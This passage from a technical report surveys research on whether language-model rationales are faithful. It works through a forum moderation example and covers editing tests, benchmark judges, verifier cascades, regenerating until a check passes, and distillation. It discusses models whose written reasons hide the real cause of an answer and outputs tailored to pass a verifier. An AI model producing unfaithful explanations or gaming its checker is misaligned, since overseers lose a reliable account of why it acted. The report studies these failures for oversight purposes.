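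Their other results support the defenders more directly. When the hint was in the question's metadata, or was a pattern of black squares marking the answers, more samples made little difference. Zaman and Srivastava accept this as a sign of genuine unfaithfulness. Their objection shows that written reasoning can still be relevant to the answer when it doesn't mention the hint, but not that it reliably records why the model gave that answer.

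### Editing the reasoning

Another way to test whether a model uses its reasoning is to edit the text and see whether the answer changes. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, describe four such tests, which Lanham and colleagues introduced in 2023:

- cut the reasoning short and ask for the answer at once;
- insert a mistake and let the model continue from there;
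- replace the reasoning with dots;
- paraphrase the reasoning so far and let the model continue.

In the first three tests, an unchanged answer counts as a sign of unfaithfulness, because the answer did not depend on the original text. Paraphrasing keeps the meaning the same, so in that test a changed answer is the sign of unfaithfulness. Later versions of these tests delete one step at a time or measure changes in the answer's probability.

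In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) cut reasoning traces short after every token. They compared the probability of the final answer at each point with its probability after the full trace, and averaged the differences. A score near zero means that the answer was about as likely before the reasoning as after it, and they conclude that the answer was then effectively fixed before the reasoning began. After they trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 tasks with a reward for correct answers, its score was below 0.1 on 18 of them.

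A rationale can be faithful even if the model settled on the label before writing it. The forum's model could detect an insult at once, settle on "harassment" and then accurately describe the insult. Cutting that rationale short would not change the label, although the rationale gave the real reason. In the example with indirect effects, editing the rationale would change the label even though the rationale omitted the username. These tests measure whether the model used the text, not whether the text gives the right causes.

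### What the tests require

| Test | What the developer must be able to do | If the model wrote the reasons after the label |
|---|---|---|
| Change a fact or plant a hint | run the same model with the same prompt | still works |
| Predict labels on altered inputs | the same, and have a person or model make the predictions | still works |
| Delete, shorten or corrupt reasoning | make the same model continue from edited text | makes no sense, because the label came first |
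| Separate direct and indirect effects | the same, and obtain the label's probabilities | makes no sense, for the same reason |
| Read internal activity | access the model's internals | possible, but the reasons cannot have caused the label |

All of these tests need the model that wrote the label, because another model may respond differently to usernames. If the provider withdraws that model, the forum can no longer test the labels it already has. Commercial services can also restrict access. Yu and colleagues note that these services generally do not return the full probabilities of a model's possible answers.

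If moderators supplied the label and the model only wrote the rationale, testing the model cannot show why the moderators chose that label. The forum can still test whether the rationale is sound and supports the label.

### FaithCoT-Bench and the step-deletion result

A prompted judge only reads the text, so it does not need access to the original model. *FaithCoT-Bench* compares such judges and several editing tests with human labels. Its questions cover logic, common misconceptions, algebra and biomedicine, and its traces come from Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Model judges generally did best of the 11 detection methods, but they did worse on traces from the stronger models. On the logic questions, the best judge had an F1 score of 78 for Llama's traces and 55 for Gemini's.

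Angdembay and colleagues checked how much of this success came from recognizing wrong answers. They had GPT-4o mini judge 1,303 of the traces without seeing the correct answers, and compared it with simpler signals. These are the AUROCs:

| Signal of an unfaithful trace | All traces | Correct answers only | Incorrect answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer is wrong | 0.696 | cannot distinguish | cannot distinguish |
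| Prompted judge | 0.782 | 0.830 | 0.679 |
| Deleting a step barely affects the answer | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.470 |

The first and last rows cover 633 traces from the two open models. The judge also works within each group, so it does more than spot wrong answers. But it is less reliable when the answer is wrong, and most of the unfaithful traces have wrong answers. Even the 0.679 is somewhat inflated by differences between the four models. Within each model, the judge scored between 0.60 and 0.66.

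The step-deletion test averages the change in the answer's probability across deleted steps, and a larger average is supposed to indicate a more faithful trace. But a model that has truly solved a problem can often work out a deleted step again, so the deletion has little effect on the answer's probability.

In the forum's case, suppose the model labels the comment to Dana harassment because of both the insult and the order to leave. If either reason is deleted from the rationale, the model still has the other and can reread the comment. The label's probability might fall from 0.98 to 0.95 or 0.94, and to 0.97 if only the sentence about the policy is deleted, an average drop of about 0.03. Now suppose the username leads the model to argue that "Lovely roses, Dana" is sarcastic. Little else in the text supports the label, so deleting that claim might lower the probability from 0.90 to 0.50.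 Deleting each of the other two sentences separately might lower it to 0.70 and 0.84, making the average drop 0.22. The test would rate the invented argument as far more faithful.

The benchmark's results fit this explanation. For correct answers, the average change was 0.23 for traces that readers called faithful and 0.41 for those they called unfaithful. Angdembay and colleagues got a similar result when they used hints instead of readers to label the traces, with AUROCs of 0.39 for Llama and 0.25 for Qwen. However, all the faithful traces in that experiment came from problems the model had solved without a hint, which are the ones it could most easily solve again with a step missing. So the result supports the explanation but is not fully independent evidence against the test.

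### Whether readers' labels are a fair standard

Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to human judgements of faithfulness applies to both the judge model's high score and the deletion test's low score, because both scores measure agreement with human readers. A judge model's judgements may match readers' because it detects the same flaws in the text. The benchmark's judge prompt also describes the same two kinds of unfaithfulness as the annotators' instructions.

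Some of the labels in *FaithCoT-Bench* are debatable. In one example, a model says that "coma" comes from a Greek word for deep sleep, and concludes that it did not originally stand for any phrase. The annotators called this unfaithful because it overturned earlier reasoning without explanation. But the argument seems consistent, since a word borrowed from Greek is not an acronym. In another example, the only reason they gave was that the model "seems to be using post-hoc reasoning".

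Angdembay and colleagues also think it plausible that the annotators could see whether each answer was correct, which may have made them more suspicious of wrong ones. If so, this suspicion would partly explain why unfaithful traces were concentrated among wrong answers.

Some evidence suggests that the labels capture more than surface flaws. Angdembay and colleagues trained a simple classifier on Llama's internal activity to recognize traces in which a hint had changed the answer. Without further training, the classifier separated faithful from unfaithful traces among the benchmark's wrong answers slightly better than chance, with an average AUROC of 0.62. A classifier that saw only the questions did no better than chance, so question difficulty probably does not explain the result. The same experiment failed for Qwen, although a version trained on logic questions gave a positive result.

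Readers' labels are therefore useful for studying visible signs of unfaithfulness, but they are a poor final standard.

### Checking the tests on edited models

*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* evaluates tests of faithfulness without using readers' labels. Zaman and Srivastava create two versions of a model that give the same answer for different reasons. For example, one version is told that Rihanna is a researcher and the other that she is a lawyer. Both should answer no when asked whether she is a singer, but "she is a researcher" is a faithful explanation only for the first. For that version, a good test of faithfulness should score "she is a researcher" higher than "she is a lawyer".

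None of the seven measures tested on two models and four tasks identified the faithful explanation more than 50% of the time in every case. Replacing the reasoning with dots identified it 82% of the time for Qwen on simple facts, but 28% for Gemma. Paraphrasing was the most reliable measure, scoring significantly above 50% in five of eight cases. On questions that required several steps, no measure scored significantly above 50%.

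Some of the lowest scores reflect ties rather than wrong choices. A measure fails whenever it gives both explanations the same score, which yes-or-no measures often do. On simple facts with Qwen, the measure that inserts a mistake succeeded 7% of the time when it recorded only whether the answer changed, and 49% of the time when it used the answer's probability. The forum should likewise compare how often a label appears over many runs, not just check whether it changed once.

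The experiment depends on the edits working. The researchers made most of them through instructions in the prompt, and a check suggested that the edits for the analogy task often failed. The researchers also wrote the explanations for most of the tests, so the results may differ for text a model produces naturally. Even so, the large differences between models are a good reason to try a published test on a known case before relying on it. The forum can use the username as its known case and check whether a proposed test gives the rationale about Dana a low score.

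### Reading the model's internal activity

Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026) show in *Decodable but Not Faithful* that a developer with access to a model's internals cannot replace these tests by checking whether the right information is present while the model writes. They trained small language models to explain computer code while training a classifier to read facts about the code, such as its running time, from the models' internal activity during the explanation. The classifier became 98.6% accurate, but the explanations did not improve.

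For a program that sorts a list by repeatedly finding the smallest element, one model correctly labelled the running time as proportional to the square of the list's length. But it wrote in its explanation that the program "computes the sum of a list with a single pass". Only about 18% of the reviewed explanations gave the correct running time, although guessing among the three options would be right 33% of the time.

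The models had learned from explanations that did not match the code, so the experiment's design partly caused the mismatch in their own explanations. The experiment shows that a model's internal activity can contain the right information while its explanation describes something else, but it doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary models. Ananthula and Kumarappan also increased the weight of the classifier's training objective up to 10,000-fold, but the explanations did not improve because that objective did not reward the text.

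Detecting the username in the forum model's internal activity also doesn't show that the username affected the label, because a classifier might detect it whenever the prompt includes it. To find out whether it had an effect, the forum still has to change the username and run the model again.

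## Combining the checks and estimating what remains

Each check misses some defective rationales, so the forum would normally run several. It has to decide what to do with a rationale that fails one of them, and estimate how many defective rationales pass them all.

### An order for the checks

The username test should come first, even though it takes more work than some of the others. If it shows that usernames change labels, the forum has to relabel all 20,000 comments, and any work on the old rationales is wasted. The other checks can run in order from least work to most, so that fewer rationales are left for the ones that take the most work.

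| Check | Which rationales | What to do with a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Username swap | a random sample | change the prompt and relabel everything |
| Format and length rules | all | regenerate once, and send refusals to a moderator |
| Small verifier | all that pass the rules | discard clear failures and pass doubtful cases on |
| Agreement among samples | all that pass the verifier | reduce the rationale's weight in training, or send it to a moderator if the labels differ |
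| Strong verifier | doubtful cases | accept, discard or pass on |
| Moderator | remaining doubtful cases, and a random sample of the rest | correct the label or the rationale |

The agreement test needs about four extra rationales per comment from the large model, although comparing their embeddings takes almost no compute. A small verifier needs one call. If the verifier catches 80% of defective rationales and wrongly rejects 10% of good ones, running it first removes 3,680 rationales and saves 14,720 calls to the large model. If the forum discards every rationale that fails either check, the order of the checks affects only the number of calls.

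How to handle a rationale that fails a check also depends on its purpose. A forum that is building training data can discard a doubtful rationale or count it at half weight. But if the forum owes the comment's author a reason, it can do neither, so a moderator has to write or approve one.

### Sending doubtful cases to a stronger check

*When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) examines when to rely on a weaker verifier's score and when to use a stronger check, such as human review. It proves that the best policy uses two thresholds if the scores are calibrated, meaning, for example, that 70% of responses scored 0.7 are correct. The policy accepts responses that score above the upper threshold, rejects those below the lower one and sends the rest to the stronger check.

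The thresholds depend on how bad each kind of mistake is compared with the work of reading a rationale. Suppose passing a defective rationale is as bad as making moderators do 20 extra readings, and losing a good one is as bad as 5. The forum should then accept a rationale unread if its chance of being defective is below 1 in 20, and discard it unread if its chance of being good is below 1 in 5. If the scores are calibrated probabilities that a rationale is good, moderators read everything between 0.20 and 0.95.

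Few verifiers are calibrated, so Kiyani and colleagues also designed an algorithm that learns the thresholds as it runs. The developer sets a limit for each kind of error, such as letting at most 10% of wrong responses pass unread. Whenever the strong check finds a wrong response, the algorithm adjusts the acceptance threshold. It raises the threshold by 0.9 of a step if the response scored above it, and otherwise lowers it by 0.1 of a step. These adjustments balance when 10% of wrong responses score above the threshold. The algorithm adjusts the rejection threshold by the same logic, using correct responses.

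The algorithm also has to run the strong check on a small random share of the responses it would otherwise accept or reject unread. Without these random checks, nobody would notice if the weak verifier started giving bad responses high scores. Each random check stands for many unchecked responses, so the algorithm adjusts proportionally more after it.

Kiyani and colleagues tested this on small Sudoku puzzles, with GPT-4o mini proposing moves, a DeepSeek model scoring them and a program as the strong check:

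| Method | Puzzles solved | Strong checks per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap scores only | 33.6% | 0 |
| Two thresholds, 10% error limits | 39.0% | 1.24 |
| Two thresholds, 1% error limits | 43.1% | 2.87 |
| Strong check on every move | 44.2% | 5.32 |

The saving was smaller on the hardest maths problems, where the weaker check's scores were less able to separate right answers from wrong ones. The algorithm solved 60% of these problems with 2 strong checks per problem, while strongly checking every answer solved 63.5% with 2.8. The strong check for maths was GPT-4o, which was given the correct answer. A moderator has no answer key, and the method treats the strong check's verdict as true even when it is wrong.

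The error limits also hold only on average, so the forum should run separate thresholds for the two labels. The mathematical guarantee is loose at the forum's size. With 2,400 defective rationales, random checks on 5% of the unread rationales and a step size of 0.05, a 10% limit guarantees with 95% confidence only that no more than about 41% of the defective rationales pass unread. In the experiments with a 5% limit, though, the actual error rates ended within a percentage point of the limit.

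### Averaging three scores

The forum could also merge its checks into one score. Yoo, Zhang and Cao (2025), in *Self-Filtered Distillation with LLMs-generated Trust Indicators for Reliable Patent Classification*, did this for US patents. Qwen3-30B, the teacher, assigned each patent to technical classes and wrote a rationale of under 60 words. Yoo and colleagues then averaged three scores:

- **Agreement:** the mean cosine similarity among three rationales for the same patent.
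- **Class match:** the cosine similarity between the rationale and a one-sentence definition of the class, which a language model had written.
- **Judge's score:** a rating from 1 to 5 by Qwen3-32B, which read the patent, the classes and the rationale. A sigmoid function converts the rating to a number between 0 and 1.

The student model learned only to assign the classes, not to write rationales. Its training weighted each patent according to the average score and excluded patents that scored below a threshold.

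To test the scores, three annotators rated 1,000 rationales for logical consistency, fit with the class definition and technical plausibility. These are the correlations with their ratings:

| Score | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Agreement alone | 0.623 |
| Class match alone | 0.612 |
| Judge alone | 0.528 |
| Agreement and class match | 0.584 |
| Agreement and judge | 0.475 |
| Class match and judge | 0.631 |
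| All three | 0.685 |

The combined score did best, which is a reasonable argument for using several checks. But two of the pairs did worse than either of their parts, which is impossible for a plain average over the same rationales. Those two results must come from a different formula or different rationales, or contain a mistake, so the size of the gain from combining checks is uncertain.

The annotators did not rate faithfulness, so a rationale that hid the real reason for a label could get full marks on all three of their criteria. One criterion, fit with the class definition, is close to what the class match score measures, which made some correlation likely from the start.

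Yoo and colleagues call the class match "entailment", but cosine similarity can't establish entailment and can even miss a negation. The score also doesn't use the patent. In the forum example, the rationale "The comment belittles a member and tells the member to leave" would closely match the harassment policy even if the comment were "Lovely roses, Dana".

Only the judge compares the rationale with the patent, but the sigmoid leaves its rating little influence. Applied to the ratings as written, the sigmoid turns a 1 ("completely illogical") into 0.73, a 3 into 0.95 and a 5 into 0.99. A rationale rated 1 could pass a threshold of 0.8 if its agreement were 0.95 and its class match 0.72. To pass 0.9, even a rationale with perfect agreement and a rating of 5 needs a class match of about 0.71, so the strictest threshold mostly selects text that resembles a class definition. Dividing the rating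 by 5 instead would give the judge's rating more influence.

The judge and the teacher are both Qwen3 models, although the paper describes the judge as independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that models with the same base architecture make more of the same mistakes, so this judge may accept errors that a model from another family would flag.

The threshold had a large effect on the student:

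| Threshold | Micro-F1 | Macro-F1 | All classes exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.821 | 0.401 | 0.648 |
| 0.7 | 0.837 | 0.439 | 0.677 |
| 0.8 | 0.890 | 0.462 | 0.793 |
| 0.9 | 0.960 | 0.404 | 0.930 |

Micro-F1 counts every class assignment equally, so common classes dominate it. Macro-F1 averages over the classes, so rare classes count as much as common ones. Macro-F1 peaked at a threshold of 0.8 and fell almost to its starting point at 0.9, probably because the strictest threshold removed too many examples of rare classes. Yoo and colleagues nevertheless chose 0.9 for their main results. Weighting patents by their scores without a threshold gave the same micro-F1 and macro-F1 as ordinary training on labels.

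The rise in the share of exactly right answers from 0.648 to 0.930 is suspiciously large. The method's formula removes patents only from training, but the paper doesn't report whether the threshold also removed any of the 49,900 test patents, or how many patents passed each threshold. If the threshold did remove test patents, the remaining ones may have been easier, because patents with stable, definition-like rationales are probably easy to classify. Testing every version of the student on all 49,900 patents would show whether the filter improved it. Until then, the 0.930 is weak evidence that it did.

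### What two checks leave behind

Suppose the forum discards every rationale that fails either an agreement check or a verifier. The agreement check catches 50% of the 2,400 defective rationales, and the verifier catches 80%. Each also wrongly rejects 10% of the 17,600 good ones, independently of the other. The number of defective rationales that remain depends on whether the two checks miss the same ones.

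The agreement check leaves 1,200 defective rationales. If the two checks miss defects independently, the verifier misses 20% of those, and 240 remain. If the agreement check misses every defect that the verifier misses, it removes none beyond those the verifier catches, and 480 remain.

| | Independent misses | Fully overlapping misses |
|---|---|---|
| Defective rationales kept | 240 | 480 |
| Good rationales kept | 14,256 | 14,256 |
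| Total kept | 14,496 | 14,736 |
| Defective share | 1.7% | 3.3% |

Either result is much better than the original 12%. But if the misses overlap completely, the forum would pay for four extra rationales per comment and lose another 1,584 good rationales to the agreement check without catching any more bad ones.

Now suppose that 1,000 of the good rationales, or 5.0% of the original 20,000, are unfaithful, for example because a username decided the label. If neither check detects the problem, each rejects 10% of them, as it does with other good rationales, and 810 remain. If the checks' misses are independent, those 810 make up 5.6% of the 14,496 rationales kept. The share rises because the checks remove a larger fraction of the defective rationales than of the unfaithful ones. It could rise further, since a username that always produces the same label also makes the rationales more consistent.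 If neither check rejected any of the 1,000, they would make up 6.8% of the rationales kept.

### Measuring the overlap

The forum can measure the overlap by running both checks on its golden set and looking only at the 48 defective rationales. Suppose it gets this result:

| | Verifier caught | Verifier missed |
|---|---|---|
| **Agreement caught** | 22 | 2 |
| **Agreement missed** | 16 | 8 |

At these catch rates, about 5 of the 48 would get past both checks if the checks were independent, and 10 would if their misses overlapped fully. The actual count is 8, which suggests that about 400 of the 2,400 defective rationales would remain. The 95% range is about 210 to 710, which includes both the 240 and the 480 calculated above. Checking 2,000 rationales by hand would narrow the range to about 300 to 525 if the proportions stayed the same.

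Researchers often express overlap as a *phi coefficient*, the correlation between two lists of yes-or-no results. For a table with a and d on one diagonal and b and c on the other, it is

φ = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

Here φ is 0.31. Even if one check missed every defect that the other missed, φ would be only 0.51, because the two checks miss different numbers of defects. The forum should therefore look at the number of shared misses as well as φ.

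Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used φ to measure how much a panel of judges from seven model families was worth. The judges classified entailment between sentences, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average φ between two judges' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

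When all nine judges agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. Independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all be wrong together. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings. The forum's sarcastic comments would pose the same problem.

Different kinds of models can make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 84 errors that a decision model had made with high confidence. Three language models repeated them in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with an expected 121. One suggested explanation is that all the models followed the wording of the criterion where the human label departed from it. If the forum's policy is unclear about sarcasm, every verifier that reads it may make the same mistake.

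Other results are more encouraging. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that the errors of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by only 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding tasks. But even independent verifiers share some errors by chance, and these figures should be compared with that baseline. If two independent verifiers are each wrong 10% of the time, the errors they share make up about 5% of all the errors either makes. At an error rate of 30%, the figure is about 18%.

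*Theoria* (2026) compared judges that assess the whole argument with a method that examines each change between reasoning steps. The two approaches failed on substantially different problems. Accepting a solution only when both approved it raised precision by 4 to 5 percentage points, to 95–96%, but only 42–47% of the solutions passed. A forum might accept that loss if it needs a small, clean training set, but it could not if it needs a reason for every removal.

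Repeating the same verifier is the least promising option. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, calculated the effect when half of the answers are correct and each verdict passes all the correct answers and an average of 30% of the wrong ones. If the verdicts were independent, 99.8% of the answers that passed five in a row would be correct. With a correlation of 0.3 between verdicts on the same wrong answer, the figure is 95.3%. The wrong answers that pass the early verdicts are mostly ones the verifier tends to accept, so later verdicts remove fewer of them.

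A verifier may miss some defects every time. If it always misses those in 240 of the forum's defective rationales, at least 240 will remain no matter how many times the verdict is repeated. Repetition also removes good rationales. In another of Han's examples, a verdict passes correct answers only 67% of the time on average. The share of correct answers among those that passed peaked at 79% after five verdicts and fell to 62% after twenty.

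Han tested the theory only on simulated data, but it leads to a cheap measurement. The forum can run its verifier twice on each defective rationale and calculate the correlation between the two sets of verdicts. If the correlation is high, the forum should spend its money on a different kind of check. The defects used in this test must be the forum model's own mistakes, not planted ones.

Once the forum knows which verifiers share mistakes, it can give them less weight in a vote. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) did this with three judges and got higher accuracy than either a majority vote or weights based on accuracy alone.

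### Auditing what the checks keep and discard

After the checks, moderators should read a random sample of the rationales that passed. This measures the remaining defects directly, without assuming anything about how the checks overlap. If 11 of 400 are defective, the estimate is 2.8%, with a range of about 1.5% to 4.9%.

They should also read a sample of the discarded rationales to see which good ones the checks remove. If the checks miss errors independently, the forum discards 5,504 rationales, of which 3,344 (61%) are good. If most of those explain comments that quote an insult to report it, the forum has removed the examples that would be most useful for training a student model. The golden set of 400 rationales would give the same overall rate of wrongful rejection, but it contains too few unusual comments to show which kinds the checks remove.

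*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) includes an audit of this kind. The researchers train a model to find counterexamples to false theorems and check each one with a program. One researcher independently judged 101 counterexamples that the program had accepted and 76 that it had rejected. The program was right about 99 of the accepted counterexamples and 74 of the rejected ones.

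The paper reports a false-accept rate of 2.0% because 2 of the 101 accepted counterexamples in the audit were wrong. In this report, the false acceptance rate is instead the share of wrong items that the check accepts. To convert the paper's figure into this rate, the forum needs to know how many counterexamples the program accepted and how many it rejected. With these audit results, the program would pass about 15% of wrong counterexamples if it accepted 90% of those it checked, but only 0.2% if it accepted 10%.

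### Regenerating until a check passes

When the verifier rejects a rationale, the forum could ask the model for new ones until one passes. Every comment would then have an accepted rationale, but more of the accepted rationales would be defective than if the forum discarded the rejected ones.

Suppose 18,000 of the comments are easy, and the model writes defective rationales for 5% of them. The other 2,000 are hard, and it writes defective rationales for 75% of those. This still gives 2,400 defective rationales. The verifier again passes 20% of defective rationales and 90% of good ones.

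| | Discard rejected rationales | Regenerate until one passes |
|---|---|---|
| Defective, easy comments | 180 | 208 |
| Defective, hard comments | 300 | 800 |
| Total rationales | 16,320 | 20,000 |
| Defective share | 2.9% | 5.0% |

Discarding removes most of the hard comments from the set. Regeneration puts them all back, but 40% of their rationales are defective, because each new attempt is another chance for a bad rationale to pass. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives the general rule that the less often a model gets an item right, the more likely a passing answer is to be wrong.

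*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) shows that as attempts increase, the chance of ending up with a correct answer levels off at the share of correct answers among those the verifier accepts. A panel of judges won't necessarily raise that limit. On one set of maths problems, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight judges, and adding judges made accepted answers less reliable. Reliability falls when a majority vote increases false acceptances by a larger factor than correct ones. This did not happen on a set of science questions, so Iyengar recommends using a small labelled pilot to choose the number of attempts and judges. A golden set with several rationales per comment could serve as the pilot.

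The table assumes the verifier's mistakes on repeated attempts are independent. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) suggests they may not be, and that one verifier can be right or wrong about a whole group of answers to the same prompt. If the forum's verifier misreads a joke as an insult, it may accept every rationale that makes the same mistake. Adding verifiers to a vote does not remove this dependence, so the paper's method instead uses a verifier chosen for each category of question.

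The problem can get worse if the model is shown why the verifier rejected its last attempt, because it can then tailor the next one to what the verifier accepts. *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut, 2026) presents a stopping rule for this situation. The rule compares the verifier's latest scores with those of known wrong attempts from the same round of earlier runs, and calculates an *e-value*, a number that averages at most 1 when the attempt is wrong. A wrong attempt therefore has at most a 1% chance of reaching 100. If the forum allows five attempts and accepts the first that reaches 100, the chance of accepting a wrong one is at most 5%.

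The rule works however the model adapts, provided that new runs resemble the earlier ones, but it needs a lot of labelled data. The e-value cannot exceed the number of known wrong attempts plus one. To reach an e-value of 100, the forum would need at least 99 defective rationales from each round, and its golden set has 48 in total. Hegazy and colleagues can relax this requirement by tuning the rule on the earlier runs. They tested it on simulations and protein design, not on written explanations.

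Asking a model to repair a rationale can introduce new errors. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) trained a small model to correct faulty solutions and leave correct ones alone. The model fixed 5 solutions and broke 26, which lowered accuracy from 83% to 71%.

Regeneration is most harmful when the forum keeps the label fixed. Suppose the username has led the model to label "Lovely roses, Dana" harassment. No good rationale for that label exists, but if each defective attempt has a 20% chance of passing, the model has a 67% chance of producing one that passes within five attempts, which would give the forum a more convincing argument for a wrong label. The forum should let the model choose the label again with each attempt, allow only one or two attempts, and send the comment to a moderator if those attempts fail. It should also audit regenerated rationales separately,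 using moderators or a verifier that played no part in selecting them.

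## What filtering does to the model trained on the rationales

Once the forum has filtered its rationales, it can use them to train a student that labels new comments cheaply. The forum may want three things from the student: accurate labels, sound explanations, and explanations that are faithful to how the student reached the label. A filter can improve one of these without improving the others. Most studies of filtering measure only accuracy.

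### A faithful teacher can have an unfaithful student

Suppose the forum has removed usernames from the prompt, so the teacher's labels now depend on the insults and its rationales truthfully cite them. Training makes the student more likely to produce the teacher's words, but it does not copy the process behind them. If nearly every training comment that contains "leave this forum" is harassment, the student may rely on that phrase alone. It may then add a sentence about belittling because such a sentence usually comes with that label, which would make the sentence unfaithful even though it was faithful when the teacher wrote it.

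A rationale that was unfaithful for the teacher can also be faithful for the student. If usernames influenced the teacher but the student never sees them, the student has to predict the label from the comment. For the comment to Dana, it may well use the insult, which is the reason given in the rationale.

*Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) reports that students reproduced their teachers' long reasoning traces but did not acquire the policy behind their length. Some evidence suggests that students do inherit more than wording. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) examined "thought anchors", sentences in a trace on which a model concentrates its attention. After a small Llama model was trained on a DeepSeek model's traces, the two models' anchors overlapped more. But two models can attend to the same sentences and still base their answers on different facts.

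*Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) traces the origin of steps in the trained student's output by comparing how likely the teacher and the untrained student were to produce them. It finds that some steps came from the teacher even on new questions. The comparison doesn't show whether those steps affected the answer.

### Two filters with some success

Lee, Sakaguchi and Bak (2024), in *Self-Training Meets Consistency*, tested a filter called CREST on models that learn from their own rationales. For each multiple-choice question, the model writes 16 rationales. The model then uses each rationale that passes an outcome filter to answer follow-up questions about whether each option is correct. CREST discards rationales that lead to too many wrong follow-up answers. A second stage trains the model to prefer rationales that led to better answers on both the original and follow-up questions.

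These are the accuracies for Llama 3 8B, in per cent:

| Training data | Logic | Science | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationales with correct answers | 64.4 | 80.7 | 78.5 |
| Those that also passed the follow-up filter | 66.1 | 81.4 | 79.4 |
| The same, plus preference training | 69.5 | 81.9 | 81.4 |
| Labels only | 77.4 | 80.8 | 80.2 |

The follow-up filter added between 0.7 and 1.7 percentage points, and it also helped a Gemma model on all three datasets. More data can't explain the gains, because the filtered sets were smaller. On the science and common-sense questions, even the strictest filter beat the outcome filter alone, although it kept only 74% and 42% of the rationales. But the smaller sets may have helped by reducing repetition, since easy questions produce more rationales that pass an outcome filter. Training on a random subset of the same size would show whether that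 was enough to produce the gains.

GPT-4o also scored explanations for 100 of the logic questions. The follow-up filter raised the average robustness score from 2.66 to 2.92 and the average correctness score from 3.17 to 3.28. This suggests the explanations became somewhat sounder, as far as GPT-4o could judge. But training on labels alone gave much better accuracy on the logic questions, so rationales might not be worth using for a forum that needs only labels.

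CREST would need different follow-up questions for the forum because, with only two labels, asking whether each is correct mostly repeats the original question. The forum could instead ask whether the comment belittles a member and whether it tells a member to leave, then compare the answers with those of moderators.

In *Self-Rationalization in the Wild*, Yang, Glockner and colleagues (2025) trained models to label pairs of texts and explain the labels, then tested them on 19 unfamiliar datasets. They filtered the training explanations with a model trained on human judgements of explanations, removing any that it gave less than a 30% chance of being acceptable. The training sets they compared were the same size, so the number of examples can't explain the differences in results.

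The filter had little effect on the labels. The results for explanations depended on who or what scored them. These are the scores for T5-Large, an older model, after training on 128 GPT-3 explanations per label:

| How the examples were chosen | Human rating, 3 datasets | Automatic score, 19 datasets |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.623 | 0.206 |
| For diversity | 0.589 | 0.201 |
| For diversity, after the filter | 0.611 | 0.256 |

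The filter did better than selecting for diversity, but people rated its results no higher than those of random selection. With 120 rated explanations per model, differences this small could easily be due to chance. In another comparison, with 64 human-written explanations per label, the filter raised the human rating from 0.621 to 0.679.

The automatic score came from a larger version of the filter model, so it might be biased towards student models trained on explanations the filter had selected. Yang and colleagues checked this by filtering with an unrelated model. The automatic score was almost the same (0.303 instead of 0.307), which makes a simple bias of this kind less likely. However, people rated only explanations for correct labels and did not test whether those explanations were faithful.

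### Wrong answers that still taught something

Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, trained small models on traces that an outcome filter would have thrown away. Gemma 2 27B solved each training problem 64 times, and the researchers built one set of traces with correct answers and another with wrong ones. They compared both with solutions written by people. The accuracies for a student with 2 billion parameters, in per cent, were:

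| Training traces | Competition maths | School maths | Programming | Number puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written, correct | 17 | 29 | 22 | none available |
| Model-written, wrong answer | 19 | 40 | 26 | 16 |
| Model-written, correct answer | 23 | 38 | 29 | 36 |

Wrong-answer traces beat human solutions in all three possible comparisons, but they beat correct-answer traces only on school maths, and that may be because their problems were harder. The teacher had failed each of the 594 problems in the wrong-answer set at least once. The researchers drew 594 correct-answer traces at random from a pool of 6,913, so those problems were probably easier. The comparison with human solutions is fairer because both sets covered the same problems.

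The advantage of model-written rationales over human solutions probably has more to do with style than with errors. When Gemma 2 27B paraphrased the human solutions for competition maths, the student's accuracy rose from 17% to 20%. Chandra and colleagues argue that students learn more easily from text that resembles their own. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) also argues that a correct trace may not suit a particular student, and proposes showing the student the beginning of a trace and measuring how often it can finish correctly.

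A wrong answer also doesn't mean the whole trace is bad. The researchers read ten Gemma traces with wrong answers and ten with correct answers. Six of the wrong-answer traces had only minor problems, while four of the correct-answer traces were fundamentally flawed. The outcome filter was a poor guide to soundness in this small sample.

Accuracy fell when the researchers made the reasoning itself worse. They had Gemma write traces full of invented formulas and false lemmas, and mixed these with the correct-answer traces for competition maths. The student's accuracy was 23% with no flawed traces, 18% when they made up a quarter of the set, 14% at half and 8% when every trace was flawed. The forum's 12% of defective rationales would probably do less harm than a similar share of Gemma's flawed traces, because many of the forum's contain only one error. But the experiment is still a reason to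 remove bad reasoning, even if a wrong final answer is an unreliable sign of it.

### 1,000 traces against 421

In *Hint Tuning*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a reasoning model to write shorter traces. The model scored 50.0% on AIME25, a maths competition, when trained on all 1,000 traces, and 43.3% when trained only on the 421 with correct answers. On HMMT25, another maths competition, the scores were 53.3% and 33.3%. They conclude that traces with wrong answers contain useful reasoning patterns.

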